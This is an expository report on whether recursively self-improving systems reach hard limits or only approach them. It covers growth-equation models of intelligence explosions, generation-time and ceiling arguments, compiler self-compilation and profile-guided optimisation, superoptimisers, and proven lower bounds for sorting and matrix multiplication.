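# Whether self-improving systems reach hard limits or only approach them

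## What the models of self-improvement predict, and what counts as a limit

In recursive self-improvement, each improvement to a system also makes it better at producing the next one. The term comes from artificial intelligence research, where it usually means an AI system designing a better one, but similar loops occur in ordinary computing. A compiler, the program that translates human-written code into machine instructions, can translate and speed up its own code. A game program can learn from matches against itself. Chip designers use computers to design the next generation of computers. Humans may still do part of the work in these loops.

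In the simplest mathematical models of self-improvement, a system's capability grows without limit, and in some it becomes infinite by a definite date. Real systems have finite hardware, data, time and money, so their improvement must slow or stop, though it is less obvious how. A system might reach its limit and have nothing left to improve, approach the limit forever without reaching it, or stop improving before it gets there.

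The British mathematician I. J. Good described runaway self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The passage contains no equation for the rate of improvement, so it is consistent with a machine that designs a much better successor every week or one that takes a decade over each successor and gains less each time.

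Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put rates to the idea. He took the cost of computing to halve about every four years, and assumed that the pace of this progress is proportional to the size of the computer science community. Machines as able as human researchers could join that community. Once they matched the human members in capacity, the halving time would fall to two years, cheaper computing would pay for more artificial researchers, and the halving time would fall again. With c for the size of the community (1 at the start), R for the rate of spending and A for a constant that reproduces the four-year halving, his equations combine into

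dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

For any positive R, c becomes infinite at a finite date. If the yearly budget could buy, at starting prices, machines equal to the whole human community, this takes 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years, less than five times as long as with the full budget.

Solomonoff did not believe the infinity that the equations predicted. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations stop being valid near that point, and he instead predicted a growth factor of at least 100 within 11 years.

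A simpler version of his model has become the usual illustration. The philosopher Toby Ord retells it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Whenever computing speed doubles, the digital researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

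### The growth equations

Most recent models start from a single equation, in which A stands for the ability of the system and t for time:

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the speed of improvement, k is a constant, and the exponent r sets how strongly present ability feeds back into that speed. With r = 0, there is no feedback and A grows linearly. With r = ½, A grows as the square of time, and with r = 1 it grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. When r exceeds 1, each doubling of A more than doubles the speed, so doubling times shrink and A passes every finite level before some fixed date. This is called a finite-time singularity, and it is a property of the equation whether or not any real system obeys it. Solomonoff's formula has such a singularity because for large c it behaves like the standard equation with r = 2.

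*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives an upper bound on how long A takes to become infinite. If A starts at A₀ and grows at a rate of at least kA^r, with r above 1, it becomes infinite within A₀^(1−r) / (k(r−1)). For A₀ = 1 and k = 1 per year, that is at most 1 year when r is 2, 10 years when r is 1.1, and 100 years when r is 1.01. If r is 1 and the growth rate is exactly kA, A grows exponentially but never becomes infinite.

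Economists have a theory of where r might come from. Ord traces it to a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995, in which

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers may duplicate each other's work, and β is above 0 because ideas become harder to find. In this model, a constant number of human researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth. If AI systems do the research instead, and A measures the efficiency of their software, then L becomes effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by A. If computing power stays constant, L grows in proportion to A and the exponent becomes r = 1 + λ − β. A singularity follows whenever λ exceeds β, because the extra labour then more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

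The textbook way to put a ceiling on growth is the logistic equation:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling. When A is a thousandth of K, the subtracted term lowers the speed by one part in a thousand, and the curve is hard to tell from an exponential. Growth is fastest when A is half of K, then slows, and the curve flattens out just under the ceiling. Early data contain almost no information about the value of K.

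Diminishing returns do not by themselves produce a ceiling. Ord points out that in the power-law equation, A grows without bound however steeply returns diminish. With r = −999, for example, it grows as t^0.001. No observer could distinguish growth this slow from a hard stop, because each doubling of ability multiplies the elapsed time by 2^1000, a number with 302 digits.

### Rounds that take time

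All of these equations treat improvement as continuous, but actual loops proceed in steps. A person or program builds a new version, tests it and uses it to work on the next. The time each cycle takes is the generation time, and Ord's main argument is about what happens to singularities when the model includes this time.

Ord first generalizes the standard equation to dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function. A small gain dA takes time dA/f(A), so the time needed to rise from the starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A). A singularity exists when that integral is finite. If f is a power of A, this happens whenever the exponent exceeds 1. The function A log A grows faster than A, but the integral of 1/(A log A) is still infinite. Ability then rises as an exponential of an exponential, which is faster than any ordinary exponential but finite at every date. Among continuous equations,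 only a narrow range of functions produces growth this fast without a singularity. Ord reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this range because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

Many more growth rules avoid a singularity when improvement is counted in whole rounds instead of continuous time. Let Aₙ be the ability after n rounds, and let the next round add f(Aₙ). Each round adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite after any finite number of rounds, however fast f grows. For example, the rule f(A) = A² gives a singularity in continuous time but only double-exponential growth in whole rounds.

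Round n lasts for a time Tₙ. Ord's theorem is that ability has a finite-time singularity exactly when the durations T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total and the gains from all the rounds add up to infinity. The proof is short. If the durations have no finite total, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date. If the gains have a finite total, even infinitely many rounds leave the system below some fixed level. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and carry the system past every level.

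Exceeding one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Ord imagines a system whose ability A is multiplied by 2^A in every round, while round n takes 1/n of a year. It grows extremely fast but has no singularity, because the total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, is infinite. A second system gains only 1/n in round n, but it has a singularity because its rounds shorten slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01. Having a singularity therefore implies little about how fast a system grows. If the second system's first round takes a year, its ability becomes infinite after about 100.6 years, yet one year before that it has completed about 10^200 rounds and gained only about 461 units.

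The same reasoning changes Solomonoff's example if each round needs at least 3 months to build and test a machine.

| Years elapsed | Speed, no floor on generation time | Speed, floor of 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times the start | 2 times the start |
| 3 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3.5 | 8 times | 8 times |
| 3.75 | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 | infinite | 32 times |
| 5 | – | 512 times |
| 10 | – | about 537 million times |

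With the floor, the system's speed never becomes infinite, but the system still becomes 16 times faster every year. The histories with and without the floor are identical for the first 3.75 years, so measuring speed alone during that time cannot show which one is under way.

Jafari and colleagues propose to test for runaway growth by using logs of computing power and benchmark scores to estimate how steeply the speed of improvement rises with ability. They would treat a slope above 1 as a warning and a slope below 1 as reassurance. Ord accepts such slopes as limited evidence, because a singularity depends on how the whole curve continues and data can cover only part of it. The table supports this view, since knowing how long it takes to build and test a machine would settle the matter in this example, while a record of past speeds would not. Ord therefore suggests that AI companies might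 have to report their generation times.

Doubling time can't replace generation time as a way to predict a singularity. If a system squares its ability once a month, its doubling time falls towards zero while its generation time stays at a month, and no singularity occurs. Rising percentage growth doesn't imply a singularity either. If ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continues indefinitely, ability follows roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite on every date.

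How low generation times could fall in AI research is an empirical question. Ord's examples range from decades for a successor to the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips, to months for a better way to train a model, to seconds for a change to the scaffold, the ordinary software around a model that feeds it tasks and tools. Fast loops improve only a small part of what makes a system good, so he expects them to stop producing gains while the slow parts stay as they are. This is a judgement, as he acknowledges, but it is hard to think of a loop in engineering whose duration has fallen to zero.

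### Ceilings and phases

A minimum generation time limits how fast a system can grow, and ceilings limit how far. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and could lose a game that is unbalanced against it. The next is the most intelligence that a given stock of resources can support. Hardware of a particular type, such as silicon chips, may fall far short of what physics allows for those resources, and algorithms of a particular type, such as neural networks, may fall far short of the best use of the hardware. Training data may lack whole areas of knowledge. Finally, self-improvement may stop early because of some weakness in the AI that began it.

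Most of these ceilings hold only for a particular method, so it makes sense to define a hard limit as a bound that no system can pass with the stated resources and method, whether or not any system reaches it. Several hard limits usually apply at once, and the binding limit is the one that stops or slows improvement first. For example, a different chip material can remove the ceiling set by silicon without easing the shortage of data.

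Ord combines the floor and the ceilings into a history with four phases. First, human researchers drive exponential progress at a human pace. AI then takes over more of the work and generation times fall, so the growth rate rises and progress becomes faster than exponential. When generation times can fall no further, growth settles into a new exponential at machine speed. Finally, ability nears its ceiling and growth levels off, as in a logistic curve. In this account, the two slowdowns have unrelated causes, and the faster-than-exponential phase ends long before ability nears its maximum. The sequence depends on his assumption that each round multiplies ability by a constant factor. If each round added a constant amount instead, growth would become linear once generation times reached their floor.

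### Reached, approached, stalled, lifted

This report distinguishes four outcomes. A system reaches a limit when the gap between its performance and the limit is exactly zero and no further improvement is possible. It approaches a limit when the gap keeps shrinking but never closes, which makes the limit an asymptote. It stalls when it stops improving below the known limit because it no longer finds, or no longer recognises, better versions. A change of method or resources lifts a limit when it moves the limit further away, so that improvement can resume.

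A system that has reached its limit may look the same from the outside as one that has stalled short of it. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy imagines a program that speeds up other programs and then runs on its own code. It might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. It has then reached a fixed point, where the improvement process returns the program unchanged. We can't tell from these gains whether a faster version exists. That requires outside knowledge, such as a proof that no program can do better or a better program that someone else has written.

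Self-improvement can also stall because of the evaluator, which is whatever determines whether a new version is better, such as a test suite, proof checker, game result, judge model or person. If the evaluator cannot distinguish better versions from worse ones, progress stops even if the system keeps producing better versions.

### When a gap closes

The difference between reaching a ceiling and approaching it comes down to how sharply progress slows near the top. Let g be the gap between the system and the ceiling, and suppose that it shrinks according to

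dg/dt = −c g^p

with c a positive constant. Collecting the terms in g on one side and integrating gives, for any p other than 1,

g^(1−p) = g₀^(1−p) − (1−p)ct

where g₀ is the gap at the start. If p is below 1, the right side falls to zero at the time t = g₀^(1−p) / (c(1−p)), and at that moment the gap has closed. If p equals 1, the solution is g = g₀e^(−ct), which halves again and again and is never zero. If p is above 1 the gap closes more slowly still; for p = 2 it eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t. So the ceiling comes within reach in finite time only when p is below 1. Household physics has both kinds. Water drains through a hole in the bottom of a tank with p = ½, and the tank runs dry. A cup of tea cools with p = 1 and, by the equation, never quite arrives at room temperature.

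Close to the ceiling, the logistic equation reduces to dg/dt ≈ −kg, so p is 1 and, by the test, the system approaches K without reaching it. An analyst who fits a logistic curve to a record of progress has therefore assumed an asymptote, and cannot cite the fit as evidence that the limit cannot be reached.

In Ord's argument, whole rounds of improvement keep a system from reaching infinity, but whole steps can also let a system reach a ceiling. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, one in each of 100 places, and every day a tester picks a place at random and repairs any flaw there. The expected number of repairs per day is proportional to the number of flaws left, which is the case p = 1. In the smooth equation, the number of flaws keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Because flaws come in whole numbers, however, the tester repairs the last one after about 519 days on average, and 100 of those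 days are spent on that flaw alone.

### The counting argument

For a machine with fixed memory, we can derive a limit without a growth equation. A memory of n bits has 2^n possible contents, so there are at most 2^n different programs it could hold. If every new version must score strictly higher than the last on a fixed measure, no version can recur, and improvement must end after at most 2^n − 1 steps. Yampolskiy left open whether software could improve itself infinitely many times, but under these conditions it cannot.

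The counting argument also rules out a true asymptote. Finitely many programs have finitely many scores, so there is a smallest possible gap between the best score and any lower one, and no system can keep halving its distance from the best score forever. A machine with fixed memory and a fixed scoring rule therefore either reaches its limit or stalls below it, but we cannot tell which from the counting argument.

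In practice the bound is far too large to matter. A memory of 100 bits, too small to hold thirteen letters of plain text, allows about 1.3 × 10^30 programs. At a billion improvements per second, going through them all would take some 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. With a kilobyte of memory, the number of possible programs has 2,467 digits. Any real process will meet some other limit first, and until then its progress may be too close to an asymptotic curve for anyone to measure the difference. Ord defends idealised models by pointing out that computer scientists find it useful to distinguish general computers from look-up tables, even though a big enough table can do whatever a computer does with finite inputs.

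The argument depends on two conditions. First, all storage must be counted, including any outside memory that the system can write to, and each extra bit doubles the bound. Second, the score must stay the same. If "better" means only "beats the current version", program A may lose to B, B to C and C to A, and the process can cycle through the same three programs forever, even though each new version beats the one before it.

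### Bounded and unbounded measures

So far A has stood for ability, but the same progress can look finite or infinite depending on how one measures it. Ord's example is mean time between failures, which engineers often use to rate machines. If a system fails once in 100 tasks, then once in 10,000, then never, its mean time between failures rises from 100 tasks to 10,000 to infinity, while its reliability rises from 99% to 99.99% to 100%. A graph of the time between failures would show a singularity, while a graph of reliability would show that the system had finished improving at that kind of task.

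In the gap test, let the gap g be the failure rate, and let B = 1/g be the average number of tasks between failures. If g shrinks as dg/dt = −c g^p, then B grows as dB/dt = cB^(2−p). This is the standard growth equation with r = 2 − p, so r exceeds 1 exactly when p is below 1. In that case, the gap closes in finite time, and B has a finite-time singularity at the same moment.

Many changes of scale don't affect whether improvement counts as a singularity. Chess programs have improved roughly along a straight line in Elo points, the usual rating for players. Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so their odds of beating a player of constant strength have grown exponentially. If either number went to infinity, the other would too. The choice of scale matters when one scale has a maximum and the other does not. Ord's main warning concerns the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that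 tests AI systems. This measures a system's ability by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on that kind of task, but the system could still lack abilities that the tasks don't require, and another system might do the same work with far less computing power.

The framework of Jafari and colleagues has a related difficulty. It defines a singularity chiefly as capability going to infinity, but it measures capability by how far a system's error has fallen towards an irreducible floor, on a logarithmic scale. If the floor really is irreducible, this scale has a maximum. A system that starts with ten times the minimum error can gain at most ln 10, or about 2.3 units. Infinite capability is then impossible by definition, unless the floor has been set too high. The framework also allows for a second kind of singularity, in which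 capability stays finite while the speed of improvement becomes infinite, and only this kind could occur on this scale.

Progress is easy to overstate with an unbounded measure and just as easy to miss with a bounded one. A system that scores 100% on a test can't score any higher, but it may still become faster, cheaper or better at things the test doesn't measure.

### Yampolskiy's limits and the convergence theory

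Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, also from 2015, collects the known objections to endless self-improvement. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system able to handle most intellectual tasks. Physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can do, though he considers present machines far from those limits. Some problems have complete solutions. His example is checkers, where more intelligence can't improve the results of a program that already plays perfectly. No program can solve certain other problems. If a widely held conjecture in computer science is right, programs will only ever find approximate answers to large cases of many more problems, and he expects better answers there to come from more hardware.

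Other items on Yampolskiy's list concern the evaluator and would cause stalls. Under Rice's theorem (1953), no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, and he counts "being very intelligent" as such a property. He concedes that the theorem does not apply to programs designed for a known purpose. His point that most changes involve a trade-off is harder to dismiss. If one version plays better chess and the other better poker, somebody has to decide which is the improvement. Small errors that no test catches may also accumulate over generations until they damage the system or its judgement of its successors.

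Yampolskiy also reports a result by Matt Mahoney that the information content of the nth program in a self-improving series grows no faster than the logarithm of n. The original program and the number n are enough to specify the nth program, and writing down n takes about log n digits. Yampolskiy concludes that such a system could gain very little knowledge. That is right for a closed system, but it doesn't apply to one that runs experiments or takes in data. Low information content also doesn't rule out high ability, since a short program that searches every line of play can play checkers perfectly if it has enough time.

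Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve a problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem after all, which contradicts the assumption. But the sketch uses "can solve" in two senses. If "can solve" means solving the problem with the current code, the program could not do so before and can now, which is no contradiction. If it also covers what the program could do after rewriting itself, the original assumption was false, but the program still improved.

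His own proposal, the convergence theory, is that all self-improving systems that aim at superintelligence will end up with the same software, wherever they start. The end point would be a computable relative of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a perfectly rational agent that no computer could run. If intelligence has an upper limit, he reasons, different systems will eventually reach it by different routes. They will then shorten their code to gain speed, until each has found the smallest program with that level of ability. He allows that systems may not converge if intelligence has no upper limit, if several programs of maximal ability tie for the shortest, or if the systems were built for different environments.

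The argument fails even with those exceptions, because it requires every system to reach the limit and doesn't rule out that some will stall first. Yampolskiy mentions in his longer paper that the space of designs may contain local maxima, where every small change makes things worse. The two papers also don't settle whether systems reach the limit or only approach it, since both conclude that successful systems will "asymptotically strive" towards their upper bounds. If systems only approach the limit asymptotically, none of them reaches the point where its code is supposed to start getting shorter.

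The step from speed to short code is even weaker. Programmers routinely make software faster by making it longer, for instance by storing answers in a table instead of recomputing them. The shortest program that plays perfect checkers is probably some form of exhaustive search, which would be too slow to be useful. There is also provably no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given job. If the program must finish within a time limit, the shortest one can in principle be found by trying every candidate, but the computation needed grows exponentially with the program's length.

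Systems that have reached the same limit on the same measure must score the same on it, but they can work differently inside. For example, two perfect checkers programs will never give away a won or drawn position, but they may share no code.

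## Compilers that compile themselves

An optimising compiler translates a programmer's source code into machine code and rearranges the program to run faster without changing what it computes. Since a compiler is a program, its developers can write it in the language it translates. GCC and Clang, the two main open-source compilers for C and C++, can both compile their own source code, which programmers call bootstrapping.

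A compiler that optimises itself is about the simplest self-improvement loop there is. The loop reaches a fixed point almost at once, after which recompiling the compiler with itself makes it no faster.

### The three-stage bootstrap

By default, GCC's build process compiles the same source code three times, as GCC's *Makefile Targets* describes. The compiler already on the machine, which may be old or come from another vendor, produces stage 1. Stage 1 compiles the source to produce stage 2, which compiles it to produce stage 3. The build can then compare stages 2 and 3, which should be identical apart from debugging information.

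Let S be the source code, b₀ the old compiler, and b(S) the machine code that compiler b produces from S. The three stages are

b₁ = b₀(S), b₂ = b₁(S), b₃ = b₂(S)

Stage 1 may run slower than stage 2, because the old compiler chose its instructions. But if the old compiler made no mistakes, both stages are faithful translations of S, so they produce the same output from the same input. Given S, stage 1 produces b₂, so stage 2 must also produce b₂. Therefore b₃ = b₂, and further rounds change nothing.

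GCC's developers use this fixed point as a test. According to GCC's installation guide, a difference between stages 2 and 3 normally means that the stage 2 compiler has compiled GCC incorrectly, which may be a serious bug. On a few systems the files always differ, so the comparison is useless there. If the old compiler introduced errors into stage 1, the guide lists adding a fourth stage as one possible remedy.

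However, identical files don't prove that a compiler is correct. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler with a hidden back door. Whenever it compiles its own source, it inserts the back door into the result, although the source doesn't contain it. Its stages 2 and 3 still match. The same source code therefore has at least two fixed points, one with the back door and one without, and both pass the comparison.

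### Why the gain comes only once

In *Recursion, Magic* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why this loop doesn't lead to runaway improvement. An optimising compiler must preserve the output of any program it compiles, including itself. Compiling itself therefore makes it faster but no better at improving programs. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) compares this to someone who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single bond that pays $500 a year. Their total earnings then grow by $100,500 a year instead of $100,000, but the growth is still linear. Exponential growth would require reinvesting the returns.

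Yudkowsky also considered an exception. Suppose a compiler searches for optimisations until it runs out of time and then applies whatever it has found. A faster version would search further in the same time and could produce a better compiler. If s is the speed relative to the unoptimised version, and each unit of speed buys k units of improvement, then

sₙ₊₁ = 1 + k sₙ

With k = 0.2 and a starting speed of 1, the speed rises to 1.2, then 1.24, then 1.248, and approaches 1.25. The ceiling is 1/(1 − k) for any k below 1, and there is no ceiling if k is 1 or more. Yudkowsky called the linear relationship unrealistic. A real search would eventually stop following it, because the extra speed would be too small to fit in another optimisation, and the output would then repeat exactly.

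GCC's bootstrap test requires the compiler to produce the same files regardless of how it was itself compiled, which rules out a compiler that stops searching after a set time. Compiler writers normally limit such searches by counting steps instead, so the output doesn't depend on the machine's speed.

### Measured gains

The single gain can still be worth having, especially when the compiler has data on its own behaviour. In profile-guided optimisation (PGO), developers build a version of a program that counts how often each part of its code runs. They run it on typical work, then recompile the program using the counts. For Clang, the typical work usually includes compiling Clang. LLVM, the project that develops Clang, says that users report 20% shorter compile times from this method. Phoronix's *LLVM Now Using PGO For Building x86_64 Windows Release Binaries* gives a speed-up of about 22%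 for LLVM's Windows releases. A much older experiment with GCC 3.3 showed about 7%, according to the GCC project.

LLVM's *Optimizing Clang* adds two more techniques. Link-time optimisation (LTO) lets the compiler optimise source files together rather than separately. BOLT, a tool developed at Facebook, works on the finished machine code. It moves frequently used pieces next to each other so that the processor spends less time waiting for instructions. The table shows how long different builds of Clang 7 took to compile Clang on a 48-core machine.

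| Build of Clang 7 | Time to compile Clang | Time saved over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Without PGO or LTO | 253.32 s | – |
| With PGO and LTO | 202.72 s | 20.0% |
| With PGO, LTO and BOLT | 180.11 s | 11.2% |

BOLT hardly changed the number of instructions that Clang executed, but it reduced how often the processor failed to find the next instruction in its fastest memory, from 22 to 15 times per thousand instructions. The paper on the tool, *BOLT* (2018), reports that on different hardware BOLT sped up Clang by 15.0% on top of PGO and LTO, and GCC by 7.45% on top of PGO.

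The savings overlap because these methods fix some of the same problems. PGO and LTO save 50.6 seconds, and BOLT alone saves slightly over 50, but together they save only 73.2. Some of the improvement is specific to the task used for profiling. When LLVM's developers compiled the MySQL database server instead of Clang, BOLT reduced the time from 136.06 to 126.10 seconds, or 7.3%. Adding a profile collected on MySQL reduced the time further, to 124.74 seconds.

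### Would a second round help?

A second round of PGO should add nothing. The optimised Clang produces the same output as the plain one, so developers who used it to rebuild the counting version would get the same file. That file would produce the same counts on the same work, and those counts would lead to the same final compiler. This is a deduction, because LLVM's guides include no timings for a second round, but according to LLVM's PGO instructions, users can delete everything except the final build.

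BOLT is less predictable because it usually gets its profile by sampling a running program. Samples vary, so a second run might arrange the code a little differently. There is no obvious reason for these differences to add up over many rounds.

Repetition does help in the part of BOLT that merges functions with identical machine code. Merging two functions can make the functions that call them identical, so BOLT checks again for duplicates. On Clang 7, it made 8 passes and merged 29,144 of 105,177 functions. Recompiling Clang, by contrast, gives the compiler the same source each time.

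A fixed point need not be the fastest possible compiler. *BOLT* describes a Clang that had compiled itself with PGO and LTO, yet still placed a block of code that never ran during profiling between two blocks that each ran more than 1.6 million times. Most such cases came from inlining, in which a compiler copies a small function into the places that call it. PGO had attached its counts to lines of source code, so it couldn't distinguish a copy that ran often from one that never ran. Clang would have reproduced this flaw however many times it compiled itself.

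Clang had reached the limit set by its source code and profile, because no further round could change it while those stayed constant, but it had stalled short of the best machine code for the processor. BOLT, which people had to invent, then lifted the first limit by using a different method.

### Superoptimisers

A superoptimiser, a term the computer scientist Alexia Massalin introduced in 1987, can find the shortest possible version of a very short program. It tries every program of one instruction, then every program of two, and so on. It runs each candidate on a few test inputs, which eliminates nearly all of them, and then checks whether the survivors match the original program on every input. Massalin's version relied on tests and human inspection for this check, but later ones can prove the match for code without loops. When they do, the first program to pass is provably the shortest,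 because the search has already ruled out everything shorter.

Massalin's best-known example is a function that returns −1, 0 or 1 depending on whether a number is negative, zero or positive. A programmer would normally write this with two comparisons and jumps. The superoptimiser found a version with four arithmetic instructions and no jumps, which uses the processor's carry bit.

We know that a program like this has reached its limit, which the bootstrap comparison could never establish. The proof covers only the program's length, though, not its speed.

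Exhaustive search quickly becomes impossible as programs grow. With m choices for each instruction, there are mⁿ programs of n instructions. If m is 1,000 and a computer tests a billion programs per second, testing all programs of three instructions takes 1 second, four takes 17 minutes, five takes 12 days, and six takes 32 years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle just one more instruction in the same time. Skipping obviously useless candidates extends the range somewhat, but Clang's machine code runs to tens of megabytes, or millions of instructions. Loops add another problem, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs with loops always give the same results. Yampolskiy similarly concludes that a system searching through all possible source code is guaranteed to find a better program if one exists within the search's size limit, but that the search is not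 feasible in practice.

Compiler developers can still use superoptimisers on small fragments. In 1992 Torbjörn Granlund and Richard Kenner used one to find short instruction sequences without jumps, which they added to GCC. Adding them changed GCC's source code and therefore its fixed point. It did not make GCC's output optimal, because a program built from optimal fragments can be slower than one organised differently.

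### Chiang's argument

In a March 2021 *New Yorker* essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", the science fiction writer Ted Chiang used compilers to argue against an intelligence explosion. A self-compiling compiler is a real program that improves itself, but its improvement stops almost immediately. Chiang argues that an AI might similarly make itself faster, but that the extra speed would not enable it to design something more intelligent.

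Chiang supports this with a thought experiment, quoted in *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a blogger's reply to his essay. He imagines taking an AI program as capable as an average human programmer and running it a hundred times faster for a year. He compares this to locking an average person in a room for a hundred years with nothing to do but work on a programming task.

According to *Until Its Time Comes*, an essay that agrees with most of Chiang's arguments, he thinks recursive self-improvement happens at the level of human civilisation as a whole and not in individuals. The history of compilers fits this view well. The people who developed PGO and BOLT used existing compilers to build their tools, but the ideas came from a large community of programmers and researchers.

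The usual reply is that a compiler never changes its own method of optimising. The proof that b₃ = b₂ depends on S staying the same. A system that could also rewrite S would reach a fixed point only when it failed to find a better version of S, and the proof doesn't show when that would happen. Yampolskiy distinguishes recursive self-improvement from ordinary optimisation by the system's ability to repeatedly replace its algorithm with a completely different one. In 2015, he knew of no working software that could do this.

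The reply succeeds against the compiler analogy and also weakens the thought experiment. A programmer with a hundred years could write a new optimiser, but GCC will not write one however fast it runs. Chiang may be right that one average programmer would not get very far, but that is a claim about how hard the research is, and a compiler reaching a fixed point is no evidence for it.

A system that can change its own method is not guaranteed to keep improving either. The blogger argues that even if a person with an IQ of 300 could not raise someone else's IQ to 350, raising it to 301 seems more plausible, and fifty such steps would reach 350. This works only if the steps don't get smaller or harder. Yudkowsky's time-limited compiler improves in every round, yet its total gain never exceeds 25%. He also notes that Eurisko, a 1980s program that could modify its own rules for modifying rules,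 eventually stopped finding improvements.

In his equation, the question is how large k would be for a system that redesigns itself. For an ordinary compiler k is zero, because running faster doesn't change the code it produces. This follows from the requirement that a compiler preserve a program's behaviour, so we can't use it to estimate k for systems without that requirement.

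## Algorithms with proven lower bounds

GCC's bootstrap test can show that a compiler has stopped changing, but not whether a faster compiler exists. For some narrower problems, mathematicians have proved that every possible method needs at least a certain amount of work. This lower bound helps distinguish a program that has reached its limit from one that has stalled. The best methods for sorting short lists have reached their limit, while methods for multiplying large matrices can only approach theirs. Some artificial problems have no best program.

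### Sorting by comparisons

Suppose a program must sort a list and can learn about its order only by comparing two items at a time. A list of n different items can be in n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orders, and the program must distinguish all of them to sort correctly. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. In the worst case, the program therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons, rounded up.

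Sorting three items takes at least three comparisons in the worst case, because the items have six possible orders and two comparisons can distinguish only four. An algorithm can reach this limit by comparing the first two items, then comparing the third with the larger of them and, if necessary, with the smaller.

Sorting twelve items takes at least 29 comparisons in the worst case, because the items have 479,001,600 possible orders, which is more than the 2^28 that 28 comparisons can distinguish. The method that Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published in 1959 needs 30. In 1965 Mark Wells used an exhaustive computer search to show that no method can do it in 29. Since 2^29 exceeds the number of orders by only 12%, such a method would have to split the remaining orders almost evenly at every step, and the available comparisons don't allow this. Ford and Johnson's method therefore can't be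 improved for twelve items, although the bound alone doesn't show this.

Experts can also be wrong about whether the bound is achievable. Donald Knuth conjectured that 16 items could be sorted in 45 comparisons, the lower bound for that many items. Florian Stober and Armin Weiß disproved this in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (2022), again by exhaustive search, showing that the minimum is 46.

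The exact minimum number of comparisons needed to sort a long list is unknown, but existing methods are already close to it. Merge sort, a textbook method, sorts a million items with at most 18,951,425 comparisons, about 2.5% above the proven lower bound.

Sorting time depends on more than the number of comparisons. AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that Daniel Mankowitz and colleagues described in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), searched for better machine code for sorting very short lists. It treated programming as a game in which each move adds an instruction and programs score higher for being correct and short or fast. It cut the routine for three numbers from 18 instructions to 17 and the routine for five from 46 to 42, but only matched the existing 28 for four. LLVM adopted the new routines in its C++ library, and DeepMind reported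 speed-ups of up to 70% for short lists and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000 items.

The routine for three numbers still makes three comparisons, so AlphaDev found its saving elsewhere in the code. AlphaDev's search skips nearly all candidate programs, so it does not prove that the routines are the shortest possible. Such a proof would need an exhaustive search like those of the superoptimisers. In July 2023, Cassio Neri published another routine for three numbers in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*.

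### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in AI models goes into multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The product of two n × n matrices has n² entries, and the school method uses n multiplications for each, or n³ in all. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. If c and d are the bottom row of the first matrix and e and g are the left column of the second, the bottom-left entry of the product is ce + dg. Strassen's method computes it as (c + d)e + d(g − e). This also takes two multiplications, but each result can be reused for another entry.

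The entries can themselves be matrices, so a program can cut large matrices into four blocks each, apply the same method to the blocks, and repeat this inside each of the 7 block products. Doubling n multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, so the work grows as n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807. For matrices with 1,024 rows, the number of multiplications falls from 1,073,741,824 to 282,475,249.

The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest exponent that algorithms can get arbitrarily close to. It is at most 3 because of the school method, and at least 2 because any algorithm must write down the n² entries of an n × n product. In *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication*, Alman, Duan and colleagues (2024) reported that no better lower bound was known and that many researchers hoped ω would turn out to be 2.

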